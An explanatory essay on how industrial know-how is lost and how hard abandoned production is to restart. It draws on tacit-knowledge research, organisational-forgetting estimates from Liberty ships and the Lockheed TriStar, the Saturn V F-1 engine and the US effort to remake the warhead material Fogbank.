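# Lost industrial know-how and the difficulty of restarting abandoned production

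## What is industrial know-how, and how is it lost?

Industrial know-how is the practical ability to make a product to specification. Firms and governments build it up over years of production, and they can lose it when a factory closes, a workforce scatters or a supplier stops selling. Getting it back sometimes takes years, though a project to restart production can also stall because it lacks money, competent management or a single part.

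Complete drawings for a large rocket give the shape, dimensions and material of every part. To build the rocket, an engineer also needs welders who can make the joints, a jig that can hold a fuel tank ten metres across, firms that sell the right seals and valves, and a stand for firing the finished engine.

Sources disagree about whether such drawings exist for the Saturn V, the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, whose author had looked through the federal archives, describes hundreds of thousands of pages with considerable gaps and argues that there never was a complete set. Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013) says that all the documentation is still on file. Both articles nevertheless conclude that the drawings would not be enough. The Space Review compares them to the plans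 of a house, which are useless if nobody alive knows how to hammer in a nail. Ars Technica notes that workers built each of the rocket's F-1 engines by hand, with quirks that nobody documented.

Know-how has five carriers: people, tools and test equipment, records, suppliers, and routines. People can weld a difficult joint or tell early that a batch is going wrong. Tools include jigs, moulds and gauges that often fit only one product. Records include drawings, calculations, material specifications, assembly instructions and inspection results. Suppliers have know-how about their parts that the buyer may never have had. Routines are the settled ways in which people work together, such as who checks a part before it moves on and whom they call when a test fails. No single employee knows all of these routines. The carriers depend on one another, so a plant that has lost its welders or a jig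 can be unable to resume production even if its records are excellent.

### Knowledge that people cannot tell

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded in words, drawings, formulas or files, which others can copy without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Both definitions follow the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, as quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007). An interviewer could quickly collect some tacit knowledge while its owner is still alive, but some of it is knowledge that the owner could not put into words.

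The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell." In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. Polanyi's explanation was that the cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. If he switches his attention to the movements, he can describe some of them, but he rides worse while he does so.

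Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skill into its elementary movements, can make part of tacit knowledge explicit and help in training. But a pupil who has learnt each movement separately must still discover for himself the knack of combining them. Similarly, a textbook list of symptoms is no use to a medical student until he has practised applying it at the bedside.

Polanyi extended the claim from riding a bicycle to industry, which he knew first-hand as an industrial researcher and co-owner of several patents. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes him as writing that even in making cloth and steel, a measure of "unspecifiable know-how" is essential to the efficiency of the work and the quality of the product. This is a practitioner's judgement, and it includes no estimate of how large the unspecifiable part is.

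### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later members of the North American laboratories where the technique had originated. The case suited him because it was easy to judge success by whether the laser worked. It was also a small job, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

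Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learnt from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Of the twelve transfers of information that he mapped, four involved people moving between laboratories for a long period. Even after a visit, attempts often failed and led to more visits and calls. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, had no idea why, and gave up.

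This was partly because the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own devices. A member of the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property then thought insignificant. He could see this only because of his previous experience. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. A second filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

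Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn to build the laser from an intermediary who had "all the particulars" but had never built one.

Secrecy could explain some of this, because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian group told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Where scientists left details out on purpose, the missing knowledge was explicit but withheld. The transformer is better evidence for tacit knowledge, since nobody was hiding it. Collins also conceded that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and two European laboratories had come within about six months of the Canadians on a more advanced design. An American laboratory later set out to follow an unusually full article, which included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and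 began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before the result was known.

Collins chose a new experimental field for his laser study because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so the study cannot show how much a mature industry depends on it. It does show that competent, well-equipped people can fail even with good documents. In later fieldwork on a measurement involving sapphire, Collins (2001) again attributed some, but not all, of the delay in repeating a result to tacit knowledge. The laser builders also had an advantage that a firm reviving an old product may lack, since a working laser already existed and they could telephone the people who had built it.

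### Ways of losing it

A production gap is a period when nobody makes a product, or when a producer makes too few to keep its skills and suppliers. During a gap, the carriers of know-how disappear at different speeds, and a producer may also lose some of the gains from its learning curve, which is the fall in labour or cost per unit as output accumulates. A restart means making the product again after a gap, to specification and in useful quantity, so one good unit from a workshop does not count.

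Workers with the know-how to make a product can outlast the equipment used to make it. In 1992, two decades after the last Moon landing, Rocketdyne surveyed its staff for experience with the F-1 engine, which it had built. According to The Space Review, it counted 248 people still at work and another 76 who had retired but could be called on. The tooling for the Saturn V had not survived as well. Contractors scrap large jigs, either at once or after storing them for a while, because they want the floor space for other work. Workers' knowledge is lost when they retire without successors, and successors are scarce when nobody wants the product. *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss*, a study of the violin makers of Cremona, argues that where buyers fail to recognise a product's worth, the knowledge behind it, especially the tacit part, may die out.

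Some lost tools are easy to replace. When NASA engineers took apart an F-1 rocket engine to study it, they lacked a special adapter for one bolt, so they scanned the bolt and printed the tool in metal in less than half a day, Ars Technica reported. A ten-metre jig is harder to replace because someone has to design it again before building it.

Records often go missing because the customer never owned them. The Saturn V's contractors kept much of the technical documentation at their own sites, did not share it with each other, and had no duty to keep it once their contracts ended. The F-1 engine was an exception because Rocketdyne ran a programme to preserve what it knew about it. The company produced twenty volumes of material and interviewed the engine's designers and builders, recording what they said about difficult parts and the tricks they had learned.

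Some losses happen at a producer's suppliers. Parts obsolescence occurs when a design needs a component that no one makes any longer. The component may have been a minor item for a supplier that moved on to newer products, or the supplier may have left the business. Suppliers are arranged in tiers, with the first tier selling to the final maker, the second selling to the first, and so on. A final maker that deals only with its first tier may not learn that a third-tier firm has closed until deliveries stop.

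An input can also change without anyone noticing. A supplier might switch to a purer raw material or a different cleaning agent. The new batch meets the written specification, but the product fails because it depended on something the specification left out. The laser builders' transformer was this kind of detail, one that seemed trivial but was decisive. Even a change that people know about takes work to deal with. To fire part of an old F-1, NASA's engineers had to recreate every seal and gasket because the originals had hardened or rotted. Plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that finding working substitutes took a lot of chemistry.

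Finally, a producer may be able to make a product but unable to qualify it. Qualification is the testing that shows a part, process or plant meets the customer's specification. It requires test equipment, sample products to use up, and people who can interpret an odd result. In 1992, Rocketdyne estimated that reopening the F-1 line to build an uprated version of the engine would cost $315 million, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. The estimate apparently left out the stands for firing them. NASA has since put its old F-1 test site in Huntsville, Alabama, to other uses, and the city has grown so much that a full firing there would probably break windows in the city.

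The same estimate gives some idea of what surviving know-how is worth. Rocketdyne put the original development of the F-1 at $1.77 billion in comparable dollars, more than five times the price of reopening the line. But the restart price came from the company that would have got the work, and it was never tested because NASA never placed the order. NASA probably wouldn't have wanted an exact copy of the rocket either. According to The Space Review, welding, machining and materials have improved since the 1960s, and a modern builder would want new drawings anyway. Old know-how matters most where the customer needs the same product again, or where a new design would cost more or take longer. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much money and time restarting a closed line can save compared with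 producing a new system.

### Closed, shrunken and outsourced lines

The F-1 line closed completely, but closure does not rule out a restart. Rocketdyne pointed out in 1992 that it had restarted production of its Delta rocket engines in 1989, after stopping in 1968.

A production line that has shrunk still has some of its people and equipment at work. Rocketdyne had built no new main engines for the Space Shuttle in years, because NASA reused them, but refurbishing the old ones took many of the same facilities and staff. The Space Review therefore doubted that resuming production would be a major expense. Birkler and colleagues list keeping a line "warm" on purpose as one alternative to closing it and restarting later. But a shrunken line may turn out a few good units a year indefinitely and still lack the trained workers, machines and lower-tier suppliers to make hundreds.

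When a firm stops making a product and buys it from another company instead, it may not notice that it is losing know-how, because deliveries continue while its own staff move to other work and its tools are scrapped. The supplier still has the know-how, and the firm could in principle regain some of it by hiring people who have it.

An AI-run supplier would take away that last resort. In such a producer, AI systems do most of the design, management and process control, and few or no people can do that work. Its customers might see no gap in production, but if they needed people to take over, there might be no veterans to hire. Past restarts are the closest evidence of how such a takeover would go, though the parallel is loose. AI systems could leave much fuller records than a 1960s rocket contractor did, and if they were still running, people could learn from them as the British laboratories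 learnt from the Canadians. If the systems were no longer running, people would have detailed records but no experience of making the product.

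## How quickly does a producer forget?

When a production line slows down or stops, the producer loses some of the productivity it gained from experience. Economists call this organisational forgetting. They estimate its speed from production records, by checking whether a ship or an aircraft takes more hours of labour after a slow period than before it. Their estimates range from no loss to a quarter of all accumulated experience every month. At the highest rate, a producer that stops for two years has to start again from scratch.

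### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads that went into an aircraft fell as the total number built rose. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, traces to Wright's estimates the engineers' rule of thumb that each doubling of total output cuts the inputs per unit by 20%. As a formula:

unit cost = a × E^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, E is accumulated experience in units made, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. On Wright's curve, doubling E reduces the cost to 80% of its previous value, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.322. Engineers call this an 80% curve. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours of labour, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the thousandth about 108.

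Engineers in a chemical works or a semiconductor plant learn by adjusting the process a little at a time, while workers in a shipyard or an aircraft factory learn mostly by repeating a task. Benkard suggests that this difference may affect how long the experience lasts. That seems plausible, because an engineer can record a better temperature setting in a file, but the factory loses a fitter's speed when he leaves.

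### Adding forgetting

In the ordinary learning curve E can only rise. An aircraft that left the factory twenty years ago counts for as much as one that left last month, even if everyone who built the older one has retired. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) replaced the running total with a stock that wears away:

E(t) = r × E(t−1) + output(t−1)

The monthly retention rate, r, is the share of accumulated experience that still counts a month later. If r is 1, nothing is lost and the model reduces to the ordinary learning curve. If r is 0.96, the producer loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month and adds the previous month's output. During a complete stop, the producer adds nothing, and its experience shrinks by the same proportion every month.

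A slow producer therefore never gets very good. At a steady output, its stock of experience, E, stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly addition. If a fraction r of the stock is kept each month, E levels off at monthly output divided by (1 − r), or 25 months' worth of output when r is 0.96. A factory making 40 units a month levels off at 1,000 units of experience, and one making 20 levels off at 500. On an 80% curve, each of the slower factory's units then costs 25% more than the faster factory's for as long as it keeps to that rate. Forgetting can thus raise a producer's costs even without a production gap, which is one reason to look at how often a yard delivers a submarine as well as whether it has stopped.

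Steady production also makes forgetting hard to detect. Benkard points out that the same figures could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. Most of the early studies used data from military aircraft programmes, where output was fairly smooth, so these two possibilities would have been hard to distinguish. To measure forgetting, economists need a producer whose output rose and fell sharply while its product stayed much the same.

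### Liberty ships

Liberty ships were cheap, standardised cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Some yards opened earlier than others, so researchers can compare yards with different amounts of experience at the same date. In 1965 Leonard Rapping used the yards' production figures to argue that the wartime rise in output per man-hour came from learning, not from economies of scale or new technology.

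Argote, Beckman and Epple applied their formula to these ships to estimate the rates of retention and learning together. They concluded that the yards lost about 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to the physicist César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*, quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have 3% to 14% of its knowledge left after a year.

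Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate using data he constructed from original records in the National Archives. He found much slower forgetting, at a rate that "may well be zero". The records were detailed enough for him to control for changes in the mix of ships, try other forms of the learning curve and examine how forgetting related to labour turnover.

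Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month and infers that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% the yard would lose only 31% in a year. Hidalgo's range also leaves out the possibility of no forgetting at all. His book restates the two older estimates and adds no new one.

The mix of ships matters because output per worker falls while a yard changes designs, even if nobody has forgotten anything. When yards switched from Liberty ships to Victory ships, a later design, some laid off workers until they were ready for the new programme, and others moved workers from building ships to remodelling slipways and dry docks. An economist who cannot see the changeover in the data may mistake the fall in output per worker for lost experience.

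There is also some doubt about how much of the original gain was learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme, was strongly associated with rising capital per worker and falling quality. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew.

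Both findings weaken the case for fast forgetting. Productivity gains from added cranes and machines remain after the workers leave, at least until someone scraps the equipment. Ships per worker is also a measure that counts a ship that later cracked the same as a sound one, so some of the apparent growth in know-how may have been a lower standard of work.

### The Lockheed TriStar

Benkard found a cleaner test in airliners. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body jet, between 1970 and 1984, and lost several billion dollars on the programme. Demand for air travel was so erratic that output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. Lockheed gave him records of the direct labour hours its California plants spent on each aircraft, and he used those for the first 238. The hours exclude work on large assemblies that other plants supplied, such as the complete wing.

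The hours needed to build each TriStar fell over the first 112 aircraft, much as a learning curve predicts. Number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose to a second peak at number 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. Under the ordinary formula, they should have kept falling as Lockheed built more aircraft.

Once Benkard allowed experience to decay, the formula fitted both halves of the run. Adding this one parameter cut the sum of squared errors, which measures how far the fitted hours are from the actual hours, from 12.9 to 2.9. The best-fitting retention rate was 0.952 a month.

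Part of that apparent forgetting came from a change of product. In 1978 Lockheed started building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different layout for the galley and cargo. Benkard therefore let experience with one version count only partly towards the other. He estimated that about 70% carried over, so the first -500 needed roughly 25% more labour than an aircraft of the established type. This correction raised the estimated monthly retention rate to 0.960, which means that 61% of experience survives a year instead of 55%. About a sixth of the monthly loss estimated without the correction was therefore due to the new aircraft. A producer that modernises an old design before a restart should expect to need some extra labour for the same reason, even if its workers remember everything.

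Benkard acknowledges that a loss of 4% a month is too fast to come only from individual workers losing their skill. He attributes it partly to low output, since workers spent up to four weeks on a single assembly and repeated some tasks only rarely. He attributes more of it to turnover, because Lockheed laid people off when orders fell, often could not get the same people back, and had to train new ones.

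The company's contract with the machinists' union made this worse. Senior workers had the right to move into better jobs that fell vacant, and in a layoff they could displace junior workers, who displaced others in turn. A single opening could lead to as many as ten job changes. Everyone involved might still work at Lockheed but be new to their task. The managers knew that this was expensive. They told Benkard that they had provoked a strike in 1977 to get rid of the seniority clause, but they then gave in and kept it.

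### Forgetting or missing parts?

The TriStar result has been disputed because labour hours can rise for reasons other than forgetting. In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that economists have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations do at least as well. Two of them were economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, where they analysed the cost of building the MD-80, a smaller jet.

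*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes how three economists used strikes as their first piece of evidence. During a strike, managers and supervisors replace the line workers. Costs on both the MD-80 and the TriStar rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal. The economists take this to mean that individual workers get a little rusty while the organisation forgets almost nothing. But strikes are short, aircraft production continues, and the workers come back, so this is weak evidence about a line that has stood idle for years after its workforce has left.

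Their second piece of evidence is stronger. They modelled the cost of the MD-80 with variables that earlier studies had left out, including strikes and shortages of parts. They also accounted for the parts that McDonnell Douglas sometimes took from unfinished aircraft when an airline needed one for a grounded plane. The model tracked the actual costs closely, including a period when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. When they applied the same approach to the TriStar, forgetting again had a much smaller role than in earlier work.

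Benkard had considered some of these alternatives. He rejected the 1977 strike as an explanation because it fell in a slack period and the hours peaked more than two years later. He also rejected the possibility that Lockheed had kept surplus workers through the slump, because the hours would then have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when it was high. He tested aluminium and oil prices, but these are a poor guide to whether a particular part arrived on time. Kleiner and colleagues, however, had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. The case against forgetting is therefore stronger for the MD-80 than for the TriStar, the source of the 4% estimate. That estimate is probably somewhat too high for the TriStar, but it is hard to tell by how much.

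A shortage of parts may itself be a sign of lost know-how further down the supply chain. If a second-tier supplier let its machinists go during the slump and could not keep up when orders returned, Lockheed or McDonnell Douglas would have recorded a late delivery. In a study of the final assembler, that delay counts as an alternative explanation to forgetting, but it may be evidence of forgetting in a study of whether the whole supply chain can still make the product. Clement does not report why the parts were short.

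Better data on staff can separate the effect of people leaving from that of people getting out of practice. Brachet and David used records on ambulance companies and their workers, and found that both effects were sizeable but that turnover had twice the effect of skill decay. If factories are similar, keeping the workforce together through a gap in production would prevent most of the loss, even if the workers had little to practise on. However, ambulance work is very different from building aircraft, and the ratio could be quite different in a factory.

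When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises. All three depend heavily on labour and have fairly high staff turnover, so there is little basis for applying a loss of 4% a month to an oil refinery.

### What an idle line would cost

Suppose a producer with 1,000 units of experience follows an 80% learning curve, retains 96% of its experience each month and stops production completely. The formulas give these costs for its next unit, relative to the last one before the stop.

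| Time idle | Experience left, in units | Cost of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 613 | 1.17 times |
| 2 years | 375 | 1.37 times |
| 5 years | 86 | 2.2 times |
| 10 years | 7 | 4.8 times |
| 20 years | 1 | 9.2 times |

The unit cost rises much more slowly than the experience disappears, because the learning curve is steep at the start and nearly flat later. Losing the first 600 units of experience raises the unit cost by about a third, while losing the last few nearly doubles it.

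The final row needs an adjustment. After about 14 years the stock of experience falls to one unit, and the producer's cost returns to that of its first unit. After 20 years the formula gives a stock of about a twentieth of a unit and a cost two and a half times that of the first unit. Even a producer that has forgotten everything should do no worse than when it started, so the table keeps experience from falling below one unit.

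The answer depends heavily on which study one believes. The next table applies each estimate to the same producer.

| Experience lost per month | Source of the estimate | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Cost of the next unit after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Thompson, lowest | 100% | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 3% | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | 69% | 48% | 1.3 times |
| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 38% | 1.4 times |
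| 6% | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | 48% | 23% | 1.6 times |
| 15% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, lowest | 14% | 2% | 3.5 times |
| 25% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, highest | 3% | 0.1% | 9.2 times |

At the fastest estimated rate of forgetting, two idle years wipe out everything the producer learnt from its first thousand units, but the slower estimates make a gap of that length expensive but manageable. The slower estimates deserve more weight because Thompson had better records for the same ships and could control for changes in what the yards were building.

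The example also combines a retention rate from one source with a learning curve from another. Benkard estimated the two together, and his learning curve was steeper than Wright's, with each doubling of the stock of experience cutting labour by about 35%. With his figures for both, the next unit after two idle years takes 1.85 times as much labour. His data cover only labour, so the total cost would rise by a smaller proportion if the prices of materials and bought-in parts stayed the same. In a real restart those prices might rise, because suppliers have lost know-how too.

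Recovery is slow as well. Suppose the producer had been making 40 units a month, the rate that keeps its experience steady at 1,000 units. If it resumes that rate immediately after a two-year stop, it takes 17 months to regain half the experience it lost, and each unit then still costs about 13% more than before the stop. Most producers would take longer because they could not resume the full rate immediately.

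A customer that wants to preserve know-how might therefore do better to concentrate its orders than to spread them out. Benkard used his estimates to calculate how much labor TriStars would have required on other schedules. Lockheed would have needed an average of about 374,000 hours per aircraft if it had built a single model at 20 a year, and about 325,000 at 40 a year for half as long. But the faster schedule leaves the line idle sooner, and his comparison ends with the last aircraft, so it excludes the cost of restarting production.

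### What the formula leaves out

None of these studies covered a long closure. Lockheed still built four TriStars in its slowest year, and the strikes ended. Applying a retention rate to a closed factory assumes that experience is lost there at the same steady rate as in one that is still producing a little. The loss could be faster at first, because a closure can send the whole workforce away in a week, and slower after that, because drawings and machines can remain after the workers leave.

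Know-how for the F-1 rocket engine was lost more slowly. At a monthly retention rate of 0.96, less than a ten-thousandth of the original experience should have remained after two decades, yet Rocketdyne's survey found more than 200 employees who knew the engine. Rocketdyne had kept working on other rocket engines in the meantime, which probably helped, and a formula for a single product does not account for that.

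The formula also treats know-how as a single quantity that rises or falls, so the highest cost it can predict is that of the first unit. But when Lockheed built its first TriStar, it had the engineers who had just designed it, new tooling, and suppliers under contract. A producer that restarts after twenty years may have none of these and would have to pay for them before making anything, so a restart could cost more than the first unit did.

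Different kinds of losses also don't add up the way the formula assumes. A factory that loses a tenth of its welders slows down a little, but one that loses its only source of a necessary seal stops production entirely. The effect depends on whether something else can take the place of what was lost, which can't be determined from a count of past output.

The most serious limitation is that, for any stock of experience above zero, the formula gives some number of hours that will produce the next unit. The data have the same limitation, because they include only TriStars that Lockheed managed to finish. A product that nobody can currently make to specification has no labour hours to enter, and extra hours will not help if the workers do not know what is wrong. One of the laser laboratories that Collins studied was in this position when it gave up on its exact copy of a working laser. The American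 plants that tried to resume production of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, were in the same position for several years.

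## What happened when the United States tried to make Fogbank again?

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and later dismantled the plant. In 2000 it decided to make the material again, but it had no usable Fogbank until the spring of 2008. Writers on lost know-how often cite the case as proof that an organisation can forget how to make its own product. The public record partly supports this, but it also shows that construction ran late, the programme lost money to other programmes, and a manager had no authority over the plant the programme needed.

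Most public information about the effort comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) is the public summary of a classified audit of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US warheads.

### A plant nobody expected to need

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched Trident missiles. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, Y-12 closed the Fogbank facility after completing the last W76 in 1989. NNSA has placed the decision to end production in the early 1990s, before anyone planned to refurbish the W76.

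Until 1992, the United States replaced old warheads with new designs, which it tested underground. When it stopped testing, it also stopped developing untested designs and chose to keep its existing warheads indefinitely. In 1996, the Department of Energy started a programme to make them last another 20 to 30 years by replacing ageing parts. The department began work on the W76 in 2000.

The end of nuclear testing also made Fogbank more valuable. The Navy strongly preferred it to any substitute because warheads containing it had a proven record in nuclear tests, and new materials could no longer be tested that way.

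GAO found that few records of the process had survived from the 1980s and that almost everyone with production expertise had by then retired or left. The main production facilities were gone, but Y-12 still had a pilot plant with a few machines that could make small quantities for testing.

NNSA knew this from the start and listed Fogbank among the highest risks to the W76 programme. It also had a recent warning from its first warhead refurbishment, the W87, which cost over $300 million more than planned and ran about two years late, partly because the agency was restarting a production complex that had deteriorated. GAO repeated a lesson from NNSA's own review of the W87: when resources are limited, the assumption that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

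### The three-part plan

NNSA planned to build a new Fogbank plant early enough to leave time for relearning the process. During construction, staff would practise in the pilot plant. The agency would also develop a substitute that was easier to make. This was a sensible plan for an organisation that knew it was out of practice, but GAO criticised NNSA for not carrying it out.

NNSA judged that it needed two years to test and perfect the process. It planned to start up the new plant in March 2005 and worked backwards from that date to set the construction schedule, with no allowance for delay. But Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and how to interpret them. Late in the project,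 NNSA told the contractor to follow stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which meant installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather.

The manager of the W76 programme could not settle these problems because Y-12 managed the construction and reported to a separate NNSA site office, over which the manager had no authority. When the March 2005 date passed, the manager took the problem to the head of weapons programmes at NNSA headquarters, who did not resolve it. The plant started about a year late, leaving half the planned time for relearning the process.

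The pilot plant could have made up for some of this. Staff used it from 2000 to 2003, but NNSA then moved the money to other warheads that had higher priority. In 2004, when the agency saw that the new plant would be late, it paid for more pilot work. Staff found that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, and they adjusted the process. GAO concluded that they would have learnt more if NNSA had funded all the planned work.

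NNSA considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. Its W87 review had warned against that assumption. The better reasons were that computer models at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had helped design the W76, could not yet show conclusively that a substitute would perform identically, and that the Navy did not want one. The agency did no further work on a substitute until 2007.

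### Code Blue

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants. The effort failed to produce usable material in time, and NNSA postponed the first warhead by a year. It also reconsidered using a substitute, this time with better computer models.

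| Milestone | Planned | Actual, or expected in March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| New Fogbank plant starts up | March 2005 | About a year late |
| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts to replace old W76s on submarines | April 2008 | April 2009 |

While it waited, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads. NNSA planned to catch up by producing more warheads a year than it had first intended. Its production officials told GAO that they might miss the new targets if they did not get extra resources or if anything else went wrong.

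GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems and $23 million on the substitute. The remaining $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby in fiscal year 2008. Some of that money went to maintaining the skills of technicians waiting to assemble the W76. Without it, Pantex might also have lost know-how because of the delay at Y-12.

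The total cost was $69 million, including $23 million for the substitute. Many accounts give it as $92 million, which counts the $23 million twice. The mistake is easy to make because GAO's one-page summary describes the whole $69 million as spending on Fogbank production problems.

The $69 million overrun was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA's 2009 baseline gave for the W76 refurbishment. This is only a rough guide, since the baseline went from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and then to $2.7 billion in three successive years as the agency changed the number of warheads and the overheads it counted. The overrun also excludes the construction of the new plant, so it reflects the cost of the delay rather than the full cost of the restart.

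Some reports from 2009 suggest a longer delay. Physics Today's *Refurbishing US nuclear warheads is now behind schedule* (2009), summarising the Los Angeles Times, reported that NNSA had announced the Navy's acceptance of the first warhead in February but had not delivered it. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suspected that Fogbank was no longer the cause. His follow-up, *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009), cited an NNSA spokesman who confirmed a problem with a different component but said that it had not delayed delivery either. An NNSA fact sheet dates the first deliveries to fiscal year 2009. Only the one-year delay that GAO counted can therefore fairly be attributed to Fogbank.

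### The impurity

GAO's public report does not explain what was wrong with the batches. Los Alamos explained the problem later in 2009, in an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* gives the article's title as *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*.

According to TWZ, which quotes the article, most of the people who had worked on the original process "were no longer available", so staff reconstructed it from historical records. They used the reconstructed process in a new plant that met modern health and safety rules. The resulting Fogbank was purer than the original, which was a problem because the original had depended on an impurity. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, explains that modern methods of cleaning an input had not existed when Y-12 first made the material. Engineers struggled for months before they understood that the new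 cleaning was removing something the product needed. They then revised the process to account for this, and NNSA recertified production in 2008.

Nobody at the original plant had known that the impurity mattered. They had not recorded it, tested for it or controlled it; the old cleaning method left it in. If NNSA had asked every veteran of the 1980s for the complete recipe, none could have listed the impurity as an ingredient. The case therefore differs from the loss of a craft secret when workers retire, and it does not fit the usual idea of tacit knowledge, which somebody has to possess.

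Veterans might still have helped by noticing that the new plant cleaned the input differently, or by objecting to changing a step that worked. They might also have recognised the symptoms, since the original producers had run into similar failures, but those producers had apparently never found the cause.

Keeping the plant open would probably have been more useful than keeping its staff on call. The old plant would have kept leaving the impurity in, whether or not anyone understood why. It might eventually have had to adopt the new cleaning method too, for safety or because a supplier changed what it sold. But the staff would then have seen good batches turn bad soon after a single known change. In the restart, the building, the workers and the cleaning were all new, and any of them could have caused the bad batches.

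Engineers usually assume that a purer input is better, or at worst harmless. A producer restarting an old line would therefore do well to treat every supposed improvement to an input or cleaning step as a possible cause of failure until the line has made a good product.

NNSA's engineers came to understand the process better than the original plant's staff had, because they now controlled something their predecessors had got right by accident. The agency has described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original. Outsiders cannot check this because nearly everything about the material is classified.

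### Had the agency lost the recipe?

GAO wrote in March 2009 that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". That August, after the Washington Post revisited the affair, NNSA contradicted GAO in a list of questions and answers, which appears in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It explained that the government had closed and dismantled the plant, so NNSA had to create a new one from scratch. It said the difficulties were to be expected with a new and technically complex process, and that the retirement of experienced staff "further complicated" the work.

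This view has some merit. NNSA did have enough records to reconstruct a process. The missing detail had never been in the recipe, so the organisation had never known it and could not have forgotten it. New production lines also often have trouble at first, even when the product's designers are present, so some of the bad batches might have occurred anyway.

But NNSA went too far when it claimed that it had not forgotten how to produce Fogbank. Y-12 could make the material to specification in the 1980s but could not in 2007, with a new plant and a reconstructed process. In that practical sense NNSA had lost its know-how, and it admitted in its own answers that it had lost the plant and many of the people. In the same year, its laboratory at Los Alamos titled its article about the episode "Lost Knowledge Regained". In its public reply to GAO's audit, sent in December 2008, NNSA did not dispute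 the finding about lost knowledge. It said that it generally agreed with the report, and conceded that funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out the risk plan for one of the weapons, almost certainly the W76.

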